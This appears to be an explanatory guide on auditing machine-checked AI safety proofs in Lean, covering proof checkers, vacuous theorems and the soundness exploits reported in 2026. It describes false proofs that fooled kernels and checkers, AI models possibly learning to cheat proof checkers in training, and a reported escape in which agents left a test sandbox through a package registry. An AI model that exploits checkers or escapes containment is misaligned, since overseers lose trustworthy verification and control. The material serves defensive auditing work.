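# How to tell whether a machine-checked AI safety proof applies to the deployed system

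## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what ties it to a running system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware behaves as its designers require. These proofs run to thousands or millions of small steps, too many for a person to check by eye, so a computer checks them. Some AI safety researchers hope to prove, before an AI system is deployed, that it or the software that constrains it can never do some particular harmful thing. The computer's check is very reliable, but it covers only the reasoning. Whether the conclusion is true of the deployed system is a separate question, most of which people have to settle by reading and inspection.

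### Proof assistants, specifications and formal models

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer checks. Libraries of earlier results, search procedures that fill in routine steps, and an editor make up most of the program and are there for convenience. Only one small part, the kernel, accepts or rejects proofs. It checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by the rules of the logic. If the kernel is correct, bugs elsewhere in the program cannot make it accept an invalid proof.

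The kernel accepts a proof of one exact formal sentence, the theorem statement, together with its hypotheses and the definitions it uses. For software, the theorem is that a formal model meets a specification. The formal model is the mathematical object the theorem is about, usually a set of possible states with rules for moving between them. The specification is a formal description of what the system is supposed to do or never do.

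That sentence does not refer to the deployed system, meaning the software, hardware and settings that run in use. It could not, because theorems are about mathematical objects and a server is a physical one. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) includes this distinction in its definition of a proof. It applies the distinction even to formal models that go down to the individual instructions of a compiled program, because a description of a processor's instructions is still idealized.

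Large projects stack several formal models at different levels of detail. A refinement proof links two neighboring models by showing that the more abstract one allows everything the more detailed one can do. If the abstract model allows nothing harmful, then the detailed one does nothing harmful either. The best-known examples are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. Below the most detailed model, people rely on things they have not proved. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the theorem to hold of the deployed system but has not been proved correct. It includes the proof assistant's kernel and, in most projects, the processor.

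### The form of a safety theorem

A safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, give the usual form of a theorem about one:

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

Here P is the program, x is an input and s is a number of steps. Viol(P, x, s) holds when P, after running on x for s steps, has broken the specification. The formula means that no violation occurs for any input and any number of steps. The step count makes each case checkable, because anyone can run P on x for s steps and see whether it has broken the specification. Without a limit, they might wait forever without learning whether the program will misbehave.

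A single failed test can refute a sentence of this form, but testing can't establish one, because each passed test covers only one pair of x and s. A real machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could check them all. With billions of bits nobody can, and Kang and Kim treat the real case like the infinite one. They call a system that has passed every test but has no proof a "lucky guesser". That seems harsh on ordinary engineering, where a long record without failures is decent evidence, though it is much weaker evidence when an adversary is looking for an untested case.

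A finite proof can cover every case by means of an invariant. This is a property of the program's state that meets three requirements:

1. It holds in every initial state.
2. Every possible step preserves it.
3. It rules out a violation.

Each requirement concerns a single state or a single step, so one can prove it from the code without tracing any run. The property holds at the start and each step preserves it, so by induction it holds throughout every run, and wherever it holds there is no violation. The method is about as old as programming. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits Alan Turing with a proof of this kind in 1948 and John von Neumann with another, both before Robert Floyd stated the method in general form in 1967.

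### A spending guard, proved and then deployed

Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments and wants it to spend at most 100 in total. It puts a small program, the guard, between the agent and the account. The guard keeps a running counter and makes a payment only if the counter plus the requested amount comes to no more than 100. In Lean the formal model and the theorem statement take a few lines:

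```lean
structure State where
  counter : Nat
  paid    : Nat

def start : State := ⟨0, 0⟩

def step (s : State) (a : Nat) : State :=
  if s.counter + a ≤ 100 then ⟨s.counter + a, s.paid + a⟩ else s

def run (requests : List Nat) : State := requests.foldl step start

theorem never_over (requests : List Nat) : (run requests).paid ≤ 100
```

A state consists of two whole numbers: `counter` is the guard's own record, and `paid` is the money that has left the account. `step` defines how a request for the amount `a` changes the state, and `run` processes a list of requests, starting from zero. The theorem covers lists of every length, and therefore "every number of steps".

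The proof needs an invariant stronger than the specification `paid ≤ 100`, and `paid = counter` together with `counter ≤ 100` works. The specification alone is not enough because it also holds in a state where `counter` is 0 and `paid` is 100. In that state, a request for 50 passes the guard's test, which checks only `counter`, and `paid` rises to 150. The guard can never reach that state from the start, but a proof that takes one step at a time can use that fact only if the invariant includes it.

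- **Start.** Both numbers are 0, so they are equal and below 100.
- **Step.** Take any state in which the invariant holds and any request `a`. If `counter + a` is at most 100, both numbers rise by `a`, so they stay equal and the new counter is still at most 100. If not, nothing changes.
- **No violation.** If `paid` equals `counter` and `counter` is at most 100, then `paid` is at most 100.

This argument passes Lean's kernel check when written out in Lean, and no later event can make the theorem false. But the theorem may not apply to the guard that the company deploys.

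Traffic grows, so an engineer runs two copies of the guard in parallel, each with its own counter. The agent spends 100 through each copy, which takes 200 from the account even though both copies behave as the theorem requires.

Or the company runs one copy, and the server restarts after the agent has spent 80. The counter was kept in memory, so it resets to 0 and the guard allows another 100, for a total of 180. Each further restart resets the counter again, so there is no limit on what the agent can spend in total.

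The agent might also find a company card saved in the web browser it uses for research. Card payments don't go through the guard, so the counter can stay at 40 while the agent spends as much as the bank allows.

The equation `paid = counter` fails in all three cases, but none of them exposes a mistake in the proof. The equation holds in the formal model because the model's only rule changes both numbers together. Nobody proved that the company's account works this way. Whoever wrote `State` and `step` built it into the model, probably without thinking of it as an assumption.

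A more detailed formal model would have revealed some of these problems. If the author had added a restart rule that sets `counter` to 0 and leaves `paid` alone, the second part of the proof would have failed, and the author would have found the bug before any money moved. The natural repair, which still leaves the card in the browser, is to keep the counter in a database that survives restarts and that all copies share. The repaired theorem is better, but it has new assumptions, for instance that the database never loses a write and never lets two copies act on the same old value.

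### What a proof needs and cannot supply

Kang and Kim name four conditions that must hold for an accepted safety proof to guarantee anything about a deployed system. The checker must be sound, the theory behind it must be consistent, the definitions must mean what people intend by them, and the formal model must match the deployed system. The proof itself does not establish any of these conditions.

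A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim of the kind it checks. A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs, and Lean's developers fixed soundness bugs as recently as 2026.

The theory is the set of axioms and rules that the kernel applies. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that the guard is safe. If the theory is consistent, any safety theorem of the form above that it proves is true. To see why, suppose the theory proves a program safe, but some input x₀ leads to a violation after s₀ steps. Running the program for s₀ steps is a finite calculation, and every finite calculation has a proof in the theory, so the theory also proves that the violation occurs and is therefore inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic in it can prove its own consistency, so users have to take this condition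 on trust. Someone auditing an AI safety claim can reasonably do so without further checking, because all proofs in the theory share the condition and logicians have studied it for a century.

The definitions deserve careful review, because `never_over` is useful only if `paid` is the quantity the company cares about. If the amounts leave out transaction fees or mix dollars with yen, the company can overspend even though the theorem holds. Mathematicians face this problem too. Kang and Kim cite a catalog of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. It includes a Lean result about the Riemann zeta function, with human review of the formal statements marked "unchecked".

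Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, a safety proof has to match a deployed system. Someone must decide which channels of the real system count as inputs and which real events count as violations. These decisions become definitions in the proof, so no derivation can show them to be wrong. The only way to check them is to compare them with the system.

Kang and Kim's example is the escape of July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI research system got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They left through the package registry, the only component with even limited internet access. In the tests that had validated the environment, the registry was a channel for fetching software packages, but in deployment agents could also make it send requests of its own. Nobody had proved the environment safe. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the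 same understanding of the registry would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped because the proof wouldn't have covered those requests.

Formal models can also differ from real hardware in subtler ways. They usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks change cells without writing to them, so, as Murray and van Oorschot observe, such an attack can defeat a verified system even though its proof is still valid. They also examined a formal model of the ARMv7 processor, about 7,000 lines long, that other researchers had used to prove that programs in separate address spaces do not leak information to each other. ARM's manual allows certain results to be "UNKNOWN", meaning that they can vary from moment to moment, but the formal model treats an unknown result as a fixed constant. One could therefore use the model to prove that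 an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is not a safe assumption about a real chip. Murray and van Oorschot think this discrepancy does not undermine the proofs about leaks. An auditor has to judge whether a model is accurate enough for the specific property being proved, because a model that is adequate for one theorem can be misleading for another.

Whether a formal model matches a running system is an empirical question, so it still requires ordinary evidence, such as testing. The proof reduces how much that evidence has to cover. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proofs, said that they meant people no longer had to worry about 7,500 lines of C code, only about the remaining parts.

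### Fetzer and the VIPER chip

Computer scientists argued over this gap in the late 1980s. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, had written in 1969 that programming is an exact science, in which one can find out all the consequences of executing a program by pure deduction from its text. In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) objected that this view treats two different things as one. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine causes physical events, and people learn what it will do from experience, which leaves some uncertainty. Fetzer concluded that no theorem about the program as an abstract object settles what a physical machine does, and that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

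The article drew heated replies. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, ten computer scientists called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They mainly objected that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised just that. He also drew a distinction that still holds up between absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, and relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive.

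The logician Jon Barwise tried to calm the dispute over program verification in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He traced it to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, which is confusing a mathematical model with the thing it describes. He saw program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, as trustworthy as the fit between its descriptions and the world. He thought this fit was better than average for computers running programs, but he was more pessimistic about the setting in which a computer works. Many of the bugs that reach users, he wrote, come from situations the designers failed to anticipate rather than from program errors.

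A reader then pointed out that Barwise had misquoted Hoare by omitting "in any given environment" from a sentence about executing a program. Barwise replied that restoring the phrase changed nothing, since "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

Ladkin (2019) answered Fetzer much later, in a few lines of *Fetzer*, by pointing out that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that every real program provably meets a specification logically equivalent to TRUE. This refutes the unqualified claim that verification is impossible, but it also shows how little a correct proof can establish.

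Fetzer's logic was correct, and the more careful replies conceded this. His critics were more persuasive about what follows from it. Engineers calculate satellite orbits without claiming to prove where a satellite will be, and the calculations are still useful. Problems arise when someone sells such a calculation as a guarantee, and one such case was already under way.

Both sides of the quarrel had cited the same researcher, Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, who was working on the VIPER microprocessor. Researchers at the British Ministry of Defence had designed VIPER for uses in which a failure could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear plant control. They described it at four levels:

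| Level | Description | Evidence linking it to the levels above |
|---|---|---|
| A | What each instruction should do | (top of the chain) |
| B | The steps within each instruction | Complete machine-checked proof |
| C | The main components and their connections | Partial proof, never finished |
| D | The logic gates | Simulation and case-by-case checking |

In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn explained how little even the finished link established. The descriptions at levels A and B used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never evaluated it, so the proof did not show that the chip could add two numbers. Level A also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against level A could cover resets. Cohn's work turned up errors in both descriptions that the manufactured chips did not have, apparently because the manufacturers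 had worked from other documents. The verified descriptions therefore had only an informal connection to the chips.

Promotional material quoted by Cohn was less careful, crediting VIPER with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip", in a notice collected in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, two American specialists who assessed the work for NASA, accepted only the link between A and B as a formal proof. Overall, they concluded that the designers had "intensively simulated and informally checked" VIPER but had not formally verified it.

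In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had licensed the technology and found few buyers, sued the ministry, alleging that nobody had proved the design and that the firm had wasted its money. According to a newspaper report in RISKS Digest (1991), the ministry denied the allegations and required Charter to post £75,000 as security for legal costs. The firm stopped trading in May and dropped the action, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. The dispute was about what the word "proved" covered, and MacKenzie adds that nobody had found a bug in the VIPER chips.

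### The order of an audit

AI has made proofs much quicker to write, so the limiting step is now judging what their statements mean. In Cohn's day the proof took the most work, with the link between A and B alone taking six months. In August 2026 AI agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof is 13 million lines long, but readers can rely on it because its statement is short and a program confirmed that the statement matches the one in Lean's main library, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. A safety theorem about a new AI system has no standard statement to match, and reading one is slow. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told colleagues it took about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem well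 enough to lecture on it.

An audit starts by confirming that the kernel accepted a complete proof, with no gaps and no extra axioms. The auditor then reads the theorem statement to check whether anything can satisfy its hypotheses, and whether the specification also admits behavior that its author would reject. For example, `never_over` also holds for a guard that refuses every payment. Next, the auditor lists the assumptions, including unwritten ones, and looks for where the proofs stop and ordinary code begins in the shipped product. This step would reveal a second copy of the guard. If the theorem concerns a neural network, the auditor also compares the exact arithmetic of the proof with the rounded arithmetic of the hardware. Finally, the auditor examines the environment before reaching a verdict.

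The order mostly reflects how much effort each step takes. A script can do much of the work on the checker in minutes, while questions about the environment are never fully settled. An early failure also makes the later steps unnecessary. If the theorem would be true of any program, there is no point in inspecting the servers.

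## Checking that the proof was accepted for the right reasons

A kernel can accept `never_over` even though part of the argument is missing, someone has added a false axiom, or the author has changed what `run` means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a check for each problem, from the quickest to the strictest. How many of these checks an auditor should run depends on who wrote the proof. The guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which contain code meant to mislead, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

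### Gaps and extra axioms

The auditor first builds the project from source, because a screenshot or a folder of compiled files shows only that some version of Lean once accepted something. In Lean's editor, two blue check marks next to a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of it. A command-line build that ends without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Both checks catch missing steps in the theorem's own proof and accidental bugs in tactics, the programs that write routine parts of a proof.

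The check marks miss gaps further down. Lean lets an author write `sorry` where a proof should go and fill it in later. Here the theorem about the spending guard has a complete proof, but it relies on a lemma that has none:

```lean
theorem inv_holds (requests : List Nat) :
    (run requests).paid = (run requests).counter ∧
    (run requests).counter ≤ 100 := sorry

theorem never_over (requests : List Nat) : (run requests).paid ≤ 100 :=
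  Nat.le_trans (Nat.le_of_eq (inv_holds requests).1) (inv_holds requests).2

#print axioms never_over
-- 'never_over' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

`never_over` still gets its check marks. Lean prints a warning about `inv_holds`, but the warning is easy to overlook in a project with thousands of files. The `#print axioms` command is more reliable because it lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas. Any `sorry` appears in that list as the axiom `sorryAx`. For a finished proof, the list should contain at most `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard parts of Lean's logic. The Rocq equivalents of `sorry` and `#print axioms` are `Admitted` and `Print Assumptions`.

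Any other name on the list is an axiom that someone added, and it can undermine the proof even if it looks harmless. Suppose the guard's author skips the induction and declares as an axiom that `paid = counter` in every `State`. This axiom looks like a description of the guard, but it implies that 100 equals 0, because `State` contains every pair of whole numbers, including the pair with `counter` 0 and `paid` 100. Lean can then prove anything about the guard. Rute (2025) suggested to other Lean users that each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust", which seems about right for an axiom that nobody has examined.

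### Answers from compiled code

Some proofs depend on long calculations. The kernel can do these by unfolding definitions one step at a time, but this is slow. Lean therefore offers native evaluation, which compiles the definitions to machine code, runs the code and records the answer as an axiom. Since version 4.29.0, each answer has its own axiom with `_native` in the name, while in older projects the axiom is called `Lean.trustCompiler`.

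The shortcut adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with every library function that has faster replacement code. The replacement need not agree with the definition. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, defined a value called `tralse` as true but gave it replacement code that returns false. Unfolding the definition proves that `tralse` is true, but with native evaluation Lean also accepts a proof that it is false.

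The security firm Trail of Bits found an accidental disagreement between a function's logical definition and its compiled code. In September 2026 it published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a short false proof that exploits the disagreement. The function extracts a slice from a piece of text. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Ordinary evaluation therefore proves that the slice is empty, while native evaluation proves that it contains the words "a truly marvelous proof". Any statement can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

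The kernel worked correctly here, but it took the compiled program's answer as an axiom. The theorem got its check marks, but an auditor can see where to look because the axiom list included `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and had also removed the disagreement within five days.

`bv_decide`, a standard tactic for the fixed-width arithmetic that processors use, routinely produces entries with `_native` in their names, so such an entry is no sign of bad faith. The Lean Language Reference calls this use of native evaluation generally trustworthy. But a separate checker can't confirm these steps, because it doesn't have Lean's compiler. An auditor who wants that confirmation has to ask for a proof without native evaluation.

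### Whether the proved statement is the advertised one

A clean axiom list is less reassuring when the author may be hostile, because building a Lean project runs code the author supplied. This code can redefine notation, replace the program that reads Lean files, or pass definitions directly to the kernel without the usual checks. It can also write to disk and alter the copy of Lean the auditor is about to use.

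Hanson had posted another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in January 2026, with nothing suspicious in its axiom list. The code created a malformed number, negative in memory but labeled as a natural number, and passed it to the kernel. The kernel's fast arithmetic then confirmed two contradictory claims, that the number was not at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and that it was not greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. The proof got past `lean4checker`, a tool that runs a project's stored proofs through the kernel again. This kind of rechecking catches theorems that an author has added to a project without having the kernel check them, but it loads Lean's compiled files as they are, and the malformed number survived in them. SafeVerify, a similar tool written by Lean users, failed for the same reason until its developer fixed it a few hours later.

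A tool called comparator rejected the proof. The auditor gives comparator a challenge file that contains the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the author supplies a solution file. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works in four steps:

1. It builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the author's code can reach, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It confirms that the statement in the solution matches the challenge, including every definition the statement uses.
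3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It passes the exported proof to the kernel.

In Hanson's case the export turned the malformed number into an ordinary 4,294,967,296, and the proof no longer worked. Comparator also checks that the definitions match. Without that check, an author could change `step` so that it ignores all requests, then prove a theorem that reads exactly like `never_over`. Comparator would detect that the two versions of `step` differ.

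Comparator's guarantee assumes that nobody has already built the solution on the same machine, since that build could have tampered with the challenge file. If the solution's author is untrusted, the first build should therefore happen inside comparator or on a disposable machine.

Comparator cannot catch a mistake in the challenge file, and it offers little protection if the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Its developers give the example of a challenge where the solver must supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". The solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which meets the requirement without showing whether the hypothesis is true. Only a reader can judge whether the definitions match what people mean by them.

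### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even a careful run of comparator depends on the kernel. In July 2026, comparator, the kernel and a second checker all accepted a false proof.

The Collatz conjecture states that every whole number above zero eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25 Ramana Kumar, who had earlier helped write a formally verified proof checker called Candle, published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` and listed no axioms.

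The trick depends on types. Every expression in Lean has a type, and much of the kernel's work is checking that types match. A `State` has a field called `paid`, so it makes sense to ask for the `paid` of a `State`. Asking for the `paid` of a calendar date is nonsense, and the kernel should reject any proof that does so. Kumar's proof hid such a request where the kernel did not look:

1. Lean users can define a new type in terms of a container that holds it, as when a folder contains a list of folders. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a temporary type that stands in for "list of folders".
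2. Some containers take an extra argument that nothing inside them uses. The temporary type left this argument out, so the kernel never checked it.
3. The proof put its nonsense in that argument, asking for a field of one type from a value of an unrelated type. To disguise the mismatch, it used two constants with the same hash, a short number that Lean uses to compare expressions quickly.
4. With the bad expression inside an accepted definition, the proof could derive False, Lean's name for a statement with no valid proof. Every statement follows from False, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

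Kumar's code passed the definition straight to the kernel because Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error. Brossard's August 2 security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), showed that the same method proves 0 = 1, and that the same kernel still accepts the proof when it checks it again.

The bug could also be exploited through comparator, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. The proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the unused argument, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had a separate bug. When a proof accessed a field, nanoda did not verify which type the field belonged to. Kumar's proof contained exactly the kind of nonsense that this bug let through. Someone had already reported the nanoda bug, and a corrected version was out. Kumar thought the timing was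 a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. These details come from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it in version 4.32.2, dated the same day. Brossard's advisory incorrectly stated that no stable release contained the fix. The exploit is now a standard test, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many checkers on the same proofs. Current versions of the official kernel and nanoda reject it. lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, now rejects it too, but it originally had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

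### How much a second checker adds

De Moura concluded that independent checkers still work, because fooling two of them took two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both. Lean (2026) had argued more generally, in slides dated June 4, that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

Using a second, unrelated checker protects very well against honest mistakes. If each checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, both will accept only about one in a million. That calculation fails when an attacker searches for a proof that both will accept, because the checkers' source code is public and the attacker can test candidates in private until one works. It also fails when the checkers share a design, as lean4lean and the official kernel did.

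AI systems have become good at this kind of search. Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, six days before the Collatz fix. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list five soundness bugs, including those two. Of the five, the Collatz bug and one other could get past comparator if the user relied on the official kernel alone.

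Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, found with the company's internal models, and the developers fixed them in *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*. One exploited how the kernel stores equalities. After finding that A equals B and B equals C, the kernel treated A and C as equal without checking, although its equality test does not always justify that step. The result of a check could therefore depend on which checks the kernel had already run. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves one exploit of this bug. Affected kernels repeated the error when they rechecked the proof, while kernels that derived the relevant rule independently rejected it.

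Another of Selsam's bugs arose when the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition. The kernel assumed it was not and continued instead of rejecting the proof, and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The last bug was in Lean's runtime, so it could not affect checkers built without that runtime.

No single check caught all the false proofs of 2026:

| False proof | What it fooled | What caught it |
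|---|---|---|
| Fermat, by a malformed number | Official kernel, lean4checker, SafeVerify | comparator |
| Collatz | Official kernel, comparator, week-old nanoda | Up-to-date nanoda |
| Fermat, by a text slice | Editor's check marks | Axiom list |
| Remembered equalities | Official kernel | nanoda |
| Unclear propositions | Official kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean |

By December comparator had a `--paranoid` option, which runs several independently written kernels. Lean's developers recommend it for any proof that might be malicious. Lean now comes with nanoda, lean4lean and two kernels that have correctness proofs. In late November the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 entries, and the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each rejected all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs. But many of the tests cover known bugs, so a perfect score is poor evidence about undiscovered ones.

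### Authors who are rewarded for acceptance

All three bugs that Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician or engineer writing ordinary Lean code is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. The strict checks matter most when the author gains from acceptance even if the proof is invalid. Examples include a contractor paid on delivery of a "verified" product and an entrant in a proof competition. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization, for instance, uses comparator to decide which solutions count.

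AI models can acquire the same incentive in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for outputs that pass some test, and Lean is an attractive test because it runs automatically. But an exploit that Lean accepts earns the same reward as a real proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas, warns that this could produce models practiced at deceiving both proof checkers and the people who review their work. Max adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their Lean bugs because someone asked them to look or because they were cheating in training.

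Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether such a proof will fool experts within a year. To win, Max needs an AI-generated proof that passes comparator and withstands at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers before anyone finds the flaw. Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating, but they disagree about how well a cheat can be hidden. Max argues from computer security, where ingenious attacks keep defeating systems thought to be sound. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools, thinks exploits are brittle and look odd as soon as someone inspects them in a different way. The Collatz proof supports Thomas's view so far, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was cheating, and writing out its bad definition as ordinary source code produces an error immediately. But Kumar wasn't trying to hide anything, and Thomas concedes that a small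 exploit in a very large proof would be much harder to spot.

An auditor checking an AI safety claim can use both the official Lean kernel and nanoda, and repeat the check after each kernel fix, because the checks take little processor time. Checking Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, takes about 34 minutes with the official kernel and 16 with nanoda. These kernel bugs don't cast doubt on the established AI-written proofs, because the developers have fixed them and the exploits depend on strange definitions that serious formalizations have no reason to contain. Large projects also recheck their results. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic rechecked all 29,511 theorems that the final theorem uses.

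## Testing whether the theorem is empty

Once several kernels have accepted a proof, an auditor can take the theorem as true and check whether it is vacuous. A vacuous theorem holds only because nothing can meet all of its hypotheses or because its conclusion could never fail. Kernels correctly accept such theorems because they are true, but a vacuous theorem about a spending guard would hold even if the guard let the agent empty the account.

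### Impossible preconditions and conclusions that cannot fail

People who verify programs often write their claims in a notation that goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper:

{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before program C runs and C finishes, Q holds afterward. Only a run that starts with P true and ends with Q false can refute it. No such run exists if P is impossible or Q is always true, so {false} C {Q} and {P} C {true} hold for every program C, including one that wires an account's whole balance to a stranger. A program that never finishes also satisfies the triple, even when Q is impossible, because the triple only covers runs that finish.

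A theorem can accidentally have a precondition that nothing satisfies. Suppose the guard's author wants a theorem about refunds and treats a refund as a request `a` with `a < 0`. In the formal model `a` is a `Nat`, which cannot be negative, so no request meets the condition and any statement about refunds is true. Similarly, "every tool on the approved list is harmless" is true when the list is empty, so if someone forgot to fill in the list, the theorem holds whatever the tools do. Two hypotheses can also be reasonable separately but contradict each other, which is harder to notice.

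Trivial conclusions are just as easy to write by accident. Someone might formalize "the account is never overdrawn" as `0 ≤ 100 - s.paid`. Lean stops `Nat` subtraction at zero, so 100 − 180 is 0 and the inequality holds for every guard, even one with no limit. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks of five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. The checks flagged 796 subtractions that might be cut off at zero, counting repeats across different versions of the same collection.

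### Two theorems about agents

Here a policy is a function that picks an action in each situation, and `harms` is a property that an action may or may not have.

```lean
variable {Situation Action : Type}

def Aligned (harms : Action → Prop)
    (policy : Situation → Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ s, ¬ harms (policy s)

theorem aligned_never_harms (harms : Action → Prop)
    (policy : Situation → Action) (h : Aligned harms policy) :
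    ∀ s, ¬ harms (policy s) := h
```

The whole proof is `h`, the hypothesis itself. Lean accepts it because replacing `Aligned` with its definition turns the hypothesis into the conclusion. The name `harms` stands for any property of actions, so the theorem has nothing to do with harm in particular, and the same proof would work if `harms` were renamed `rhymes`.

This theorem is circular, which makes it no more useful than a vacuous one. It isn't strictly vacuous, because some policies meet the hypothesis and others violate the conclusion. The definition of `Aligned` is fine, but all the difficulty now lies in showing that the deployed agent satisfies it, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

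The next theorem assumes that the agent does what its operator orders and never leaks the company's keys. A customer might well ask for both.

```lean
inductive Action where
  | pay | wait | leakKeys

theorem within_budget (policy : Action → Action) (cost : Action → Nat)
    (obeys    : ∀ order, policy order = order)
    (harmless : ∀ order, policy order ≠ Action.leakKeys) :
    ∀ order, cost (policy order) ≤ 100 :=
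  absurd (obeys Action.leakKeys) (harmless Action.leakKeys)
```

If the agent is ordered to leak the keys, `obeys` requires it to leak them and `harmless` forbids it, so no policy meets both hypotheses. The proof uses `absurd`, Lean's rule that a contradiction proves anything. It never uses `cost`, so it would still work if the limit were 0, or if the conclusion were that every action costs more than 100.

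The obvious repair is to have the agent obey every order except the one to leak the keys. A policy that waits when given that order then meets both hypotheses. The old proof no longer compiles, and no other proof can replace it, because nothing in the theorem limits the cost of an action.

Published work contains similar mistakes. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) is mainly a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a standard result about rational choice under uncertainty, but it adds some definitions intended for AI safety. One of them, `SafeExplorationPolicy`, is a record whose `safety_guarantee` field holds a proof that the policy never takes an action below a chosen safety level. The paper presents this as a theorem that provides "an inviolable barrier against catastrophic actions". But whoever creates such a record has to supply the proof, and the published listing doesn't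 create a record for any policy. Its only lemma returns another field of the record, much as `aligned_never_harms` returns `h`.

Another definition in *From Axioms to Algorithms* is supposed to make an AI system avoid catastrophe. It requires that for every option p with some chance of catastrophe, there is an option q that the system ranks at least as high as p. The paper proves elsewhere that every option ranks at least as high as itself, so q can be p. Even a system that ranks catastrophe highest therefore meets the requirement. Requiring q to rank strictly higher than p would at least exclude that system.

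### Requests that never arrive

Hardware engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s with model checkers, programs that explore every state a formal model can reach and report whether a property holds. If the property fails, the checker usually produces a counterexample, a run that violates it. But most checkers give no evidence beyond the verdict when the property holds, as Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi pointed out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999).

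A typical property to prove about a chip is that it eventually grants every request. The proof succeeds even if no request can ever occur, perhaps because an engineer left requests out of the model of the chip's surroundings. Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant named this "antecedent failure", after the "if" part of an if-then statement.

In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Ilan Beer and three colleagues described a way to detect vacuity automatically. In their experience, typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the model of the environment. Vacuity is therefore a common early problem, at least in hardware, and takes little effort to look for.

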